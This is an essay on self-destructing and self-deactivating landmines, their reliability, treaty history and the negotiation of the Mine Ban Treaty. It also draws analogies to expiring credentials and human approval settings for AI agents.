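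A better defence of the official figure is that "dud" covers any mine left on the ground because it did not explode or destroy itself as intended. This includes mines that never armed, whose timers had no chance to fail and which should not explode if stepped on. In Gator tests, 3 per cent of the anti-tank mines and 5 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing did not arm. At those rates, the Gulf War would have left roughly 3,500 to 5,800 unarmed Gators, more than enough to account for the contractor's count even if no timer failed.

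Tests of the Volcano, a system that throws mines from a vehicle or helicopter, support the same conclusion. Of 564 mines, 24 were duds that had not armed and 1 was a dud that could explode. The total dud rate was 4.4 per cent, within the army manual's range, but the rate of duds that could explode was only about 0.2 per cent. That second figure is uncertain because it rests on a single case. Even if the true rate were 0.01 per cent, a test of this size would produce at least one such dud about 5 times in 100.

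The proving-ground tests recorded no failures in 67,000 trials, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate under those conditions is below about 1 in 22,000. Conditions in Kuwait were different. According to American field manuals, self-destructing mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces, and in the Gulf the wind buried mines that had landed on the surface. Other tests also found faults. An army study in 2000 put the dud rate of the artillery-fired anti-tank mine above 7 per cent with its short timer and above 10 per cent with its long one. The army suspended another model, the SLAM, after it failed to destroy itself on time.

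An unarmed dud is also dangerous to handle. During testing, one anti-tank mine did not explode when triggered but went off after somebody picked it up and shook it. Former employees of the contractor said they had treated all the American mine duds as dangerous. Some described what they took to be Gators exploding in the desert more than a year after the war, with nobody nearby, perhaps because of the heat.

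The 0.01 per cent claim is therefore not believable as an estimate of what remains on a battlefield, though it might be roughly right for mines that armed properly and landed on good ground. The Kuwait count does not establish how many of the duds would have exploded under a footstep or which of them still had power, so it does not test the claim about batteries.

Even on the pessimistic figures, self-destructing mines are a large improvement on ordinary ones. If 5 per cent fail to destroy themselves, the other 95 per cent are gone in about two weeks, when nearly all persistent mines would still be armed. The contractor destroyed some 350,000 mines in its sector, including Iraqi stockpiles, and about 0.6 per cent of them were American duds. Most governments later banned self-destructing anti-personnel mines anyway, for reasons that were only partly technical.

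Timers also did less for American soldiers than the designers had hoped. A commander can use a 48-hour limit only if he knows where the mines are and when the 48 hours began. In 1991 the services often failed to pass this information on, and some units discovered during the ground offensive that they were driving through Gator minefields. Several commanders were reluctant to use scatterable mines on ground their own troops might have to cross. One postwar proposal was for mines that soldiers could switch off and on again, and the 2020 policy still encouraged the services to acquire such systems.

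### Why a dying battery is easier to trust than a timed explosion

For a mine to self-destruct, its clock has to keep time, its battery has to hold enough charge, its circuit has to send a current, and its detonator has to set off the main charge. If any of these parts fails, the mine stays in place. The parts must also work after the mine has fallen from an aircraft and spent perhaps two weeks in blowing sand.

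A mine self-deactivates when its battery runs down and nothing renews the power. This requires no signal or working clock, and rough treatment is more likely to make the battery fail early than last longer. The Department of Defense put the failure rate of self-destruct at 1 in 10,000 and that of self-deactivation below 1 in 100,000. Both figures may be too optimistic, but the simpler mechanism is a sound reason to expect the second to be lower.

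The advantage depends on how the fuze is built. Adding a battery to a mine with a spring-loaded striker achieves nothing, because the spring works without it. Designers have to make the dangerous function depend on a power supply that runs out, and make sure that nothing can trigger it without that supply. Amended Protocol II therefore prohibits fitting a self-deactivating mine with an anti-handling device that can still function after the mine has deactivated. Without this rule, a mine could be safe to step on after 120 days but still kill a deminer who lifted it.

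A mine that deactivates when its battery runs out leaves its whole charge in the ground, whereas one that destroys itself leaves a small crater and some fragments. A farmer who finds the deactivated mine cannot tell that its battery is dead, so somebody still has to clear it. It makes sense for a mine to have both mechanisms, because they fail for different reasons and leave different things behind.

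### Orders to stop and permissions that lapse

The same distinction applies to AI agents. An agent proves that it may use an account by presenting credentials, such as a password, a digital key or a token (a pass that a computer system issues for a particular use). It also needs a computer to run on, which somebody usually pays for. An owner can end an agent's access by revoking it, or can grant access that lapses unless somebody renews it.

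Revoking the access of the agent that keeps ordering winter coats after the shop's manager has left takes five steps. Somebody at the shop has to know that the agent exists, find out which accounts it uses, have the authority to close them and send the instruction. The supplier's system then has to apply it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process works only 77% of the time. The first step is probably the weakest, since the person who set the agent up has gone.

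A lapse avoids most of this chain. Suppose the supplier gives the agent a token that is valid for 30 days. The token contains its expiry date and a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the date. Each time the agent places an order, the supplier's server checks the signature and compares the date with its own clock. From the thirty-first day, it refuses the order. This works even if everyone at the shop has forgotten the agent and the agent does not cooperate.

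An AI agent's expiry timer can be more reliable than a mine's self-destruct timer, which sits inside the weapon and is exposed to the same impact when it lands. The supplier keeps the agent's timer out of the agent's reach and can test it at any time. But the server still has to check the expiry date. If it checks only when a session opens, a session that never closes may continue after the access token expires.

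Computing time can lapse in the same way. If the shop pays for three months of hosting in advance and nobody pays again, the hosting company stops the agent. The agent can then no longer use any of its accounts, including those everyone has forgotten. But stopping the agent does not cancel arrangements it has already made. If it set up a monthly order with the supplier in February, the supplier will keep sending coats.

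An agent with several credentials can still do something until the last one expires. A 30-day token for the supplier does little good if the agent also has the shop's permanent banking password, just as a dead battery does not disarm a mine that is fired by a spring. For expiry to work, a company has to find the permanent passwords its agents hold and remove them. This is more tedious than choosing a time limit, but probably more important.

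Stopping an agent can also do harm. A mine that becomes inert early may be less useful to the army that laid it, but it is safe for everyone who walks there later. An agent may be in the middle of a useful task. If it controls the heating in a greenhouse and its token expires on a freezing night, the owner may lose the crop. If it has cancelled one flight and not yet booked the next, the traveller is stranded. The greenhouse needs an ordinary thermostat that takes over when the agent stops responding, and the traveller needs a rule that lets the agent finish a purchase it has begun but not start another. Warnings before the deadline help if they go to a person who is still there to read them.

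The 1907 rule started its one-hour limit when the minelayer lost control of the mine, and an agent's timer could similarly start at the last sign of human attention. The agent would keep its access if its owner answered a question every few days, and lose it after a month of silence. This would track abandonment more closely than a fixed expiry date, but the timer would be easier to reset wrongly, because a system may count an automatic out-of-office reply as attention.

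### What defeats an expiry date

Automatic renewal is the most common way to keep an expiry date from taking effect. Many online services issue a token that lasts about an hour, along with a longer-lived one that software can exchange for fresh tokens without asking anybody. A stolen hour-long token soon stops working, but an abandoned agent can keep getting new ones for as long as the service accepts the longer-lived token. A hosting account that charges a company card every month has the same weakness. The 1907 convention also renews automatically. Governments gave it a term of seven years and promised to reopen the question before the term ended, but they also provided that it would continue unless a government withdrew. The First World War intervened, and the convention is still in force.

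A person can renew as carelessly as a machine. If the shop's new manager receives forty renewal requests on the first of each month, the manager will soon approve them all without reading them. The manager is more likely to notice the error when asked whether the shop still sells winter coats than when asked whether to continue. But the more specific question takes longer to answer, and somebody has to write it.

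Expiry may not stop every copy of an agent, because it applies to the credential rather than the program. Two copies of the coat agent that share a token will both lose access when it expires. But a copy that someone runs on their own computer, with an open-weight model and other accounts, will keep working after the shop's credentials expire. Recalling models that people have already copied is a separate and harder problem.

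Agents can also hand tasks to other agents. Suppose the coat agent asks a delivery company's agent to arrange weekly collections, and the second agent uses the delivery company's own credentials. The collections continue after the shop's token expires. The rule on anti-handling devices suggests that no permission an agent passes on should outlast the permission it came from. If the shop's token has ten days left, the delivery company's agent would get at most ten days for this task. This limit is easy to enforce when one company runs both agents. When different companies run them, the request has to include the expiry date, and the receiving system has to enforce it.

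Others may also need to know when an agent will stop. The American units that drove into Gator minefields could not find out when the mines would expire, even though each one contained a working clock. A supplier that receives odd orders from an agent is in a similar position if it cannot find out who is responsible for the agent or how long the agent's authority lasts. Including both facts in the token would take little effort.

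### A million abandoned agents

An example with invented figures shows which of these weaknesses matters most. Suppose owners abandon one million agents, each with a credential that lasts 30 days, and services fail to enforce the expiry date for 1 in 1,000 of them, the failure rate that the mine protocol allows after 120 days. If nobody has switched on automatic renewal, 1,000 agents will keep their access.

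Now suppose 2 per cent of the agents renew automatically. If N is the number of agents, a the share that renew automatically and f the rate at which enforcement fails for the rest, then N × [a + (1 − a) × f] agents keep their access.

| Share renewing automatically | Enforcement failures | Agents that keep access |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 20,980 |
| 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 20,098 |
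| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,990 |

Reducing automatic renewal would help more than perfecting the expiry check. Halving the share of agents that renew automatically removes almost 10,000 of the 20,980 remaining agents, while making enforcement ten times more reliable removes fewer than 900. Revocation would still be useful as a back-up, like a second mechanism in a mine. If owners later found and stopped half of the remaining agents, 10,490 would be left. But expiry and revocation may fail together, because an owner who sets up automatic renewal and forgets about it is also unlikely to remember to revoke the agent.

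A shorter limit reduces the time an abandoned agent can act but makes more work for owners who still use their agents. If owners abandon agents at random points in the cycle, a 30-day credential leaves each one active for 15 days on average, and a 7-day credential for three and a half. If a million other agents are still in use and each renewal takes a person one minute, monthly renewal would take about 200,000 hours of work a year, and weekly renewal about 870,000. Busy owners would be tempted to automate renewal, which would let abandoned agents keep running. It seems better to set the period according to what the agent can do. An agent that can spend a company's money might need a person's approval every week, while one that only reads the weather forecast could run for a year.

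No public count appears to exist of agents that still hold working credentials after their owners have moved on, so nobody can say whether 2 per cent is far too high or far too low. Hosting companies, banks and large employers could each produce a count for their own systems. They could list every credential that an agent used in the past month, ask the named owner of each whether the agent is still needed, and count how many owners reply within a week. This would be like clearing one sector of Kuwait. A laboratory test that lets a token expire and confirms that the server refuses it would be closer to the proving ground, and would not show how many owners had switched on automatic renewal.

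## Why most states banned the mines that switch themselves off

In late 1994 the United States and Britain tried to persuade other governments to accept timers as the solution to the landmine problem. Under their proposed export-control regime, countries would give up or reduce their persistent mines, which have no timer, and replace them with non-persistent ones. According to a Human Rights Watch position paper (2004), the plan won hardly any support, met considerable hostility and failed within months.

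Governments tried a similar idea when they revised the CCW's mine rules in 1996. Amended Protocol II requires timers on anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, but armies may still lay mines without timers by hand inside areas they fence, mark and watch. Human Rights Watch calls the revision a failure. The rules did become law and still bind the United States, China and India, but they did not satisfy the governments that by then wanted to ban every anti-personnel mine. Those governments began the Ottawa Process later that year, and the resulting Mine Ban Treaty makes no exception for mines with timers.

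Human Rights Watch campaigned for that treaty, so its paper presents one side's case. But readers can test most of its arguments with arithmetic or against later events.

### What supporters of timers argue

William Perry, the US defence secretary, gave the main argument for timers when answering a student's question in April 1996 (Kozaryn, *DoD Plans to Use Self-Destructing Land Mines*, 1996). Perry called anti-personnel mines a terrible weapon because they stay in the ground for years after the battle and blow up innocent people. A mine that self-destructs in two weeks avoids most of this harm. Perry saw timers as an interim step towards eliminating anti-personnel mines.

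Later officials treated timers as a lasting solution. The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* of January 2020 put the chance that an American mine is still active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. At that rate, the 117,634 mines that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War would have left, on average, fewer than one active mine. The dud count from Kuwait included mines that could no longer fire, so it does not refute this figure.

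There is also a military argument for mines. *Landmines: Background and Congressional Concerns* (Congressional Research Service, 1998) explains that early anti-tank mines were easy to remove, so armies laid anti-personnel mines among them to slow down anyone who tried. Without that protection, a few soldiers on foot can open a lane for a column of tanks. A Pentagon memo of 2 December 2025 adds that mines keep units from being outflanked, and do so with fewer soldiers and munitions than other methods need (Department of War, 2025). These benefits matter most to an outnumbered defender in the first days of a war, when a mine with a 15-day timer works as well as one that lasts for decades.

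American officials have often cited Korea. Perry predicted that if the allies gave up mines there, thousands of their soldiers would die, along with tens of thousands of civilians, though Kozaryn reports no calculation behind these numbers. Korea is also a weak argument for mines with timers, because minefields along the border have to last for years. President Clinton's policy of May 1996 therefore claimed the right to use persistent mines there as well as non-persistent ones. Mines with timers would help mainly after an invasion had begun, when the defenders needed new minefields quickly. South Korean forces have taken over the existing minefields from the United States, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington.

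Many retired officers doubted that the army needed anti-personnel mines at all. *In Its Own Words* (Human Rights Watch and Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, 1997) recounts how fifteen former commanders publicly urged President Clinton in April 1996 to ban every type. They included James Hollingsworth, who had commanded American troops in Korea, and Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the Gulf War coalition. In a study published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 1996, experienced military officers examined 26 conflicts and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in the outcome.

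That is a demanding test, because few weapons decide a war on their own. A minefield that saves a battalion is valuable even if it does not change the war's outcome. The study is good evidence against the Pentagon's description of mines as "a vital tool", but it does not show that they are useless.

*In Its Own Words* also draws on army records to argue that American mines often hurt American soldiers. During the Korean War the army shipped 120,000 mines to units of the Eighth Army and could later account for only 20,000. North Korean and Chinese troops dug up many American mines and laid them again. In Vietnam, US Marines estimated that 90 per cent of the parts in enemy mines and booby traps were American. These are serious points against persistent mines, but they partly support timers, since a mine that will blow up within 15 days is not worth stealing. The two organisations also cite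 the fact that mines caused 34 per cent of American casualties in the Gulf War as evidence against non-persistent mines, but that figure does not separate American mines from Iraqi ones.

Distrust of the timers is a better objection. Timothy Connolly, a Gulf War veteran who later worked at the Pentagon, said many officers had told him privately that they would never use scatterable mines in their own area, because they would not trust the timers with their soldiers' lives. A mine that commanders refuse to use is of little value to an army.

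American practice since 1991 suggests that the need for anti-personnel mines is modest. US forces are known to have used one only once since then, in Afghanistan in 2002, and the government has spent more than $1 billion on systems that could replace them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Proposed US Landmine Transfers Gravely Threaten Civilians* (2024). But the United States did not have to defend itself against a larger army in those years, and that is the situation its planners worry about.

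### Why poorer states refused the offer

The 2004 paper's main political argument is that countries with only persistent mines would not give them up while richer countries kept advanced ones. Human Rights Watch names Cambodia and Mozambique as countries that would not have considered doing so. It reports that other governments said they were unwilling to make the world safe for American mines and American mine exports.

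Prices help explain this refusal. The simplest persistent mines cost about three dollars each. The US Army spent $209 million over 14 years on the MOPMS, a box of self-destructing mines that soldiers carry into position, and stopped production at 50,000 mines, which works out to $4,180 per mine. A longer production run would have lowered the price, but not to near three dollars. Under a timer rule, a poor army would have had to buy mines from a richer country or go without. It would also have lost the type it had most use for, since a mine that lasts 15 days cannot guard a border for years. A total ban at least put the same restriction on every government that joined.

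The collapse of the 1994 plan supports this argument, and Cambodia and Mozambique joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The 2004 paper's further claim that there would be no treaty if governments had allowed timers is harder to accept, because nobody tried a bargain in which every country gave up persistent mines by a fixed date and the rich ones paid for replacements. According to the same paper, the governments promoting timers never proposed an immediate ban on persistent mines. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also did not accept a total ban, so the fairness argument explains the choices of governments that were willing to give up mines better than those of governments that were not.

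The paper also warns that rebel groups would reject a timer rule because they cannot afford the technology. This is probably true, but it is not a reason to prefer a total ban, because rebel groups can ignore a ban just as easily.

### More mines for a shorter time

An army that knows its mines will soon self-destruct may lay more of them or mine the same ground repeatedly. Aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands in minutes. The Red Cross's experts expected a large strike of this kind to cause far more civilian casualties than a conventional minefield, and they thought self-destruction would not prevent casualties in the first days.

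To test this with invented numbers, suppose an army can either lay 1,000 persistent mines by hand or scatter 20,000 non-persistent ones. Of the scattered mines, 95 per cent destroy themselves on day 15. All but 20 of the remaining 1,000 stop working on day 120, and those 20 keep working until somebody clears them. That is 1 in 1,000 of the mines scattered, the most that Amended Protocol II allows. A mine-day is one working mine on the ground for one day.

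| Invented example | 1,000 persistent mines | 20,000 non-persistent mines |
|---|---|---|
| Working mines in the first two weeks | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Mine-days if clearance takes 20 years | 7,300,000 | 548,600 |
| Mine-days if clearance takes 1 year | 365,000 | 409,900 |

If the ground stays uncleared for 20 years, the non-persistent mines create less than a tenth of the total exposure that persistent mines do. The army would have to scatter about 266 non-persistent mines for each persistent one to cancel that advantage. If somebody clears the ground within a year, the non-persistent mines create slightly more exposure. Clearance has often taken decades, so non-persistent mines usually create less exposure over the long run.

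It does not favour the people who are there in the first two weeks, when there are twenty times as many working mines. Soldiers can also fence and map a minefield they lay by hand, but nobody can accurately mark one scattered by a jet. The Red Cross's experts were right to worry about those first days. They also predicted that scattering mines from a distance would probably lead to many more casualties after wars end. That is convincing for mines without timers, but hard to reconcile with mines whose batteries die within four months.

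Most of this objection is about scattering. The argument from numbers would be much weaker against mines with timers that an army laid by hand behind a fence. But armies developed timers largely for mines that they could not lay by hand, so governments in the 1990s mostly had to consider timers and scattering together.

### Clearing ground that may be safe

A dead mine looks like a live one, so Human Rights Watch concludes that a field of expired non-persistent mines takes about as much time and money to clear as any other minefield, and possibly more. It does accept that mines on the surface are easier to find until plants or sand cover them.

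The cost of clearance depends mainly on the area that deminers have to search. An army report cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026) puts the average Gator minefield at 650 by 200 metres, or 13 hectares. A team that expects three duds there has to check nearly as much ground as one that expects three hundred. Connolly found after the Gulf War that American minefields around Kuwait were unmarked and that nobody could provide maps of them, which makes the area to search even larger.

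The argument is sound on cost but weaker on danger, because a farmer who crosses the field before the team arrives is much safer if nearly all the mines have blown up or gone dead. But most farmers will stay away if they can see a few mines in the grass, so the land produces nothing even if every battery is flat.

### Civilians who are there before the timer runs out

Amended Protocol II allows a mine to stay active for up to 120 days, and Human Rights Watch objects that civilians now often go home sooner than that. Events in Iran in March 2026 suggest that mines can endanger civilians even earlier, because some never leave.

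Four munitions experts identified American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines in photographs from a village outside Shiraz, in southern Iran. Aircraft drop these mines using the Gator system, and the United States is the only party to the war known to own it. A ballistic missile site lies about five kilometres away, so the mines may have been meant to obstruct mobile launchers. Iran's state news agency reported at least one death. A Canadian journalist accompanied by government representatives photographed a bloodstain where witnesses said a 31-year-old father had died. The details remain uncertain because US Central Command declined to comment and the Iranian government had an interest in publicising civilian deaths.

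A BLU-91/B responds to the magnetic signature of a large vehicle and should not detonate when a person walks past. But a CBS News report on the Shiraz mines cites Iranian state media as saying that some exploded after people handled them. The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* notes that mines of this type are not known to have anti-handling devices but are still dangerous to move. The mines would have endangered anyone living in the village even if all had been set to the shortest timer, four hours, and none had failed.

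Self-destruction is itself dangerous because it sets off the mine's charge. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, quotes a survivor in Ukraine whose farm Russian forces had hit with scatterable mines. The mines went off about every 50 minutes throughout the day, and the last exploded at around three the next morning. Children normally played in the yard, but rain had kept them indoors.

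A warning would help, and Amended Protocol II requires one when mines may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. But an air force that announces where its mines are and when they will expire also tells the enemy when to cross the minefield.

### One exception after another

Once a treaty allows one kind of mine, every government can argue that its own kind should be allowed too. According to Human Rights Watch, when the United States said it needed non-persistent mines for fast-moving warfare, other governments replied that they needed persistent mines for long borders and that fences kept civilians out of those minefields.

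The American position showed how exceptions multiply even within one government. In 1994 Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines. His 1996 policy still supported a worldwide ban, but it made exceptions for persistent and non-persistent mines in Korea and, until a ban took effect, for non-persistent mines everywhere else. American negotiators later made further requests at the treaty conference in Oslo. After the United States declined to sign, Clinton set 2006 as the date for joining, provided alternatives were available by then.

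His successors reversed one another. George W. Bush decided in 2004 that the United States would never join, according to the Stimson Center's *Good News Bad News Story US Landmines Announcement*, although he promised to stop using persistent mines after 2010. In June 2014 Barack Obama's administration said it would no longer produce or acquire anti-personnel mines and would work towards joining. Officials called this an interim step in a review begun in 2009, according to Just Security. That September they ruled out using the mines outside Korea.

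Donald Trump cancelled the Obama policy in January 2020, when the White House said it could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage". Commanders regained the authority to use non-persistent mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances. Joe Biden restored the rule limiting mine use to Korea in June 2022, but in November 2024 he agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, and he approved a second batch twelve days later. The US government described these mines as non-persistent, but the treaty forbids its members to acquire even non-persistent ones. By the end of that year, the Stimson Center had counted seven American landmine policies since 1996.

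In the memo of 2 December 2025, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, reversed the policy again by rescinding the Biden rules. He also ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days. He said he expected the new policy to set no geographic limits, leave decisions to regional commanders, and restrict the destruction of stocks to mines that are unsafe or do not work. Until he signs the new policy, an interim one lets commanders use non-persistent mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". They must tell the secretary as soon as practicable after authorising their use.

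The 90 days ended on 2 March 2026. On 6 April, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked what the current policy was. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the review's outcome since, so the interim policy presumably still applies. The United States last made anti-personnel mines in 1997, and the Stimson Center warns that nobody can be sure how reliable the stockpile is after nearly thirty years.

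The rule against using persistent mines has survived every policy change since Bush. The 2025 memo still commits the department to it, with no exception for Korea. Each new president could easily undo the wider promises because none had become a treaty obligation. The rule on persistent mines probably lasted because it required the armed forces to give up only mines they no longer wanted.

### A ban based on the trigger

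The Mine Ban Treaty classifies a mine by what sets it off, regardless of how long it lasts. Dispensers in the Gator system, for example, often hold both the anti-tank BLU-91/B and the anti-personnel BLU-92/B, which throws out tripwires. A member of the treaty may not own the BLU-92/B, even if it would destroy itself after four hours, but may own an anti-vehicle mine with no self-destruct timer.

Even if the main problem with mines is their long life, banning those that switch themselves off has two advantages. First, a rule based on the trigger is far easier to apply than one based on a timer. An inspector can see a tripwire, but judging a timer requires test data, and the Pentagon and its auditors still disagreed about such data more than ten years after the Gulf War. Second, the ban protects people from the start, including the hours before a timer would have switched the mine off.

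The treaty does not cover command-detonated weapons or anti-vehicle mines, even those with anti-handling devices. The exemption for anti-vehicle mines has caused the most trouble, because some have fuzes so sensitive that a person can set them off by accident, such as by walking into a tripwire or a tilt rod. Treaty members disagree about whether such a mine is legal because its maker meant it for vehicles, or illegal because a person can explode it. In Shiraz, the legal distinction apparently mattered less than the risks that anti-vehicle mines share with anti-personnel mines. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that these risks are similar because neither type discriminates between targets.

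### Spider, a mine with a switch

Spider, a weapon the American army developed as an alternative to anti-personnel mines, is hard to classify under the treaty's definition. Soldiers place small launchers on the ground, and each one throws out tripwires. When somebody disturbs a wire, the launcher sends a radio signal to an operator, who can look at the situation and decide whether to fire a grenade. Used this way, Spider is command-detonated, because the tripwire only alerts the operator.

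The original design also had a switch that the army called a battlefield override. With it on, the launcher fired when somebody disturbed a wire, without waiting for the operator. This would be useful if the operator were dead or busy, or if the enemy were jamming the radio. But the switch turned Spider into a victim-activated weapon in a second, with no change visible from outside.

The army could have argued that Spider was not an anti-personnel mine under the "primarily designed" wording of Amended Protocol II, because an operator controlled it in its main mode. The Mine Ban Treaty omits "primarily", which makes this argument much weaker. A launcher with the override is designed to explode on contact with a person, whatever else it is designed to do, so a member state probably could not even stockpile it. The army reportedly removed the override from later versions.

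The Claymore has a similar choice of modes, but members of the treaty may keep it if they use it only with a hand-held switch. The difference is that a soldier has to attach a tripwire before a victim can set off a Claymore, whereas Spider's maker built in everything that mode needed. This fine distinction depends on the second mode requiring a visible extra part.

Software usually has no such part. A drone that asks an operator to approve each attack, or an AI agent that asks a shop's manager to approve each order, may need only a changed setting to act without asking. A law covering every system that could run without approval would cover many harmless programs, but if it covered only systems currently running that way, an owner could pass an inspection and then change the setting. It may work better to regulate the change itself, by limiting who can turn approval off, recording when they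 do it, and turning approval back on after a fixed time.

### The exception that governments did accept

In 2008 many of the governments that had refused an exception for mines accepted one for another weapon. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but its definition leaves out any weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
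- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Two European artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, fit this description. Each releases two submunitions, which scan the ground for an armoured vehicle as they fall and fire at it if they find one.

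Limiting the number of submunitions in each shell answers the earlier objection to scatterable mines. A common older American shell of the same calibre carries 88 bomblets, so if a tenth of them fail, it leaves about nine duds. At the same failure rate, a newer shell with two submunitions leaves an average of 0.2.

Governments also had recent evidence from Lebanon that self-destruct fuzes were not enough by themselves. Israel had used M85 bomblets with these fuzes there in 2006, and about a tenth failed to explode, far more than tests had suggested. The final text therefore treats self-destruction as one condition among several. It sets no maximum failure rate, so governments can decide whether a weapon is legal without first settling disputes over test results. They can check the limits on number and weight by opening the weapon, then counting and weighing the bomblets.

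The timer also has a different purpose in these weapons. A mine is meant to wait, so its timer determines how long it remains dangerous in normal use, whereas a SMArt or BONUS submunition is meant to act within seconds, and its timer matters only if something goes wrong. An expiry date on an AI agent that books one trip and then shuts down is like the submunition's timer, because it matters only in the rare case that the agent fails to stop. For an agent that reorders stock indefinitely, the expiry date is the main limit on how long it acts without supervision, so setting it correctly matters much more.

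The bargain was probably also easier to accept politically. In 1994 the United States and Britain had asked other countries to give up cheap mines while keeping the type they preferred themselves. In 2008 Britain, France and Germany agreed to destroy large stocks of ordinary cluster munitions, and the exception protected only a small number of expensive shells. Poorer countries still could not afford those shells, but nobody was asking them to disarm while richer countries kept most of their stocks.

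The exception did not persuade the largest military powers, including Russia and the United States, to join the convention. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and in 2026 the United States and Türkiye disclosed plans to transfer more of them to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). The convention also does not apply to mines, even when an aircraft scatters them from a dispenser. Neither treaty therefore covers Gator's anti-tank mines, and Amended Protocol II is the main agreement that restricts their use.

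## How the ban was negotiated outside the consensus forum

Amended Protocol II came out of a CCW review conference that met in three sessions between September 1995 and May 1996. By the time the conference closed, more than 40 governments supported a total ban on anti-personnel mines, but the protocol left most such mines legal. Nineteen months later, 121 governments signed a treaty that banned them all. Governments had moved the negotiations to a new setting, with different rules about who could vote and what happened when they disagreed, while the mines themselves had stayed the same.

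### What the consensus rule did in 1995 and 1996

France had asked for the conference in 1993. According to Goldblat's *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, its main tasks were to strengthen the 1980 mine rules and to consider a new protocol on lasers designed to blind people. At the first session, in Vienna, delegates agreed on lasers but not on mines, so they met again in Geneva in January and April 1996.

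The United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996) covers the closing session on 3 May. The conference president, a Swedish diplomat named Molander, said he would treat the new mine protocol as adopted if he heard no objection. Nobody objected, but many delegations criticised the protocol over the next few hours.

Every government could block the protocol, but this power was much more useful to those that wanted to keep their mines. If the conference had failed, the weak rules of 1980 would have stayed in force, and governments that wanted a ban would have lost the few improvements on offer. Mexico, which had proposed a ban with 34 other states, doubted that the protocol was progress at all but still adopted it. Belgium accepted it to save the conference from failure. Ireland's delegate called it "the outside limit of what was possible to secure by consensus".

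A text that needs everyone's agreement can forbid only what every participant is willing to give up. India wanted to outlaw all scatterable mines but keep mines for long-term border defence. The United States wanted to keep scatterable mines with timers, so the protocol permits both kinds of mine.

A small number of governments also insisted on up to nine years to meet the standards for timers and for making mines detectable. Australia's delegate called this delay a precondition for agreement. Switzerland expected the protocol to take two or three years to enter into force, so some standards might not apply for 11 or 12 years. Croatia regretted that negotiators had lowered the required effectiveness, apparently of self-destruct timers, to 90 per cent.

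The veto explains these delays better than it explains the absence of a ban. Nearly half of the 51 states at the final session supported a total ban, according to *Third Session of the Review Conference of States Parties* (1996), a Red Cross report. Molander thought that most states probably did not support one. A ban would therefore have failed a two-thirds vote among the same states, so its supporters needed a different group of states as well as a different voting rule.

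Despite the consensus rule, the conference also banned the use and transfer of blinding lasers before any army had used them. Governments gave up little by agreeing because these lasers, as Goldblat notes, had limited military value, whereas many armies still wanted mines.

### How campaigners built support

In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Some of them treated the injured or cleared mines, so the campaign could report what its own staff had seen.

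The International Committee of the Red Cross had similar evidence from its medical teams, which treated a growing number of civilians with mine injuries in the late 1980s, and it began to raise the alarm (ICRC, 2025). In February 1994 its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, called a worldwide ban the only truly effective solution.

This public support mattered because the Red Cross stays neutral in wars and works closely with armed forces. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, argue that it could oppose a weapon without favouring either side in a conflict. Both men belonged to the Red Cross delegation at the final negotiations, so they are describing their own employer's success. They also argue that the Campaign and the Red Cross complemented each other, because the Campaign could publicly criticise particular governments, while the Red Cross employed professional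 officers who could talk to military circles that campaigners often could not reach.

Landmine survivors made their case to the negotiators in person. Peace Magazine's *Vienna Conference Fails* describes victims attending the 1995 session in wheelchairs, and a mock minefield in the city centre where a Buddhist monk sat meditating. Campaigners also delivered a petition with 1.7 million signatures. By May 1996 they had 2.5 million, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting (Second Part)* (1996). At that meeting Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs, told delegates that it was easy to "legalize new war toys" inside big buildings, far from the hospitals, and asked them to come and see for themselves.

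Governments normally decide which weapons they need, and critics have to show that a weapon is unnecessary. The ban's supporters tried to reverse this burden of proof by asking the defenders of mines to show that mines were worth the harm. The Red Cross's 1996 study of past conflicts supported this demand. In Geneva, Ireland asked governments that called mines indispensable to consider that they might be wrong. Afghanistan's delegate asked what "responsible" use of mines could mean, and whether anyone would dare to call the Soviet Union, which had mined his country, irresponsible.

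The Red Cross also compared mines with poison gas, which most of the public already found repugnant, so a government that defended mines had to explain why they were different. The comparison was persuasive, but it could not settle how useful mines were. A government may fail to justify a weapon in public and still have good reasons to keep it, some of them secret.

### From Ottawa to Oslo

At the closing session in Geneva, Canada announced that it would host a meeting for governments and organisations that supported a comprehensive ban. The meeting took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Fifty states were full participants, including the United States, Britain and France. Another 24 came as observers, among them Russia, India, Pakistan and South Korea. China was in neither group.

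Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, ended the meeting by inviting every government to return within fourteen months, before the end of 1997, to sign a finished treaty. The lawyer Casey-Maslen writes that Axworthy and his staff had realised that the tradition of consensus in UN disarmament talks would block a ban. According to Maslen and Herby, the invitation surprised the governments present. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a ban by then, and few people could have known whether enough of them would return to sign.

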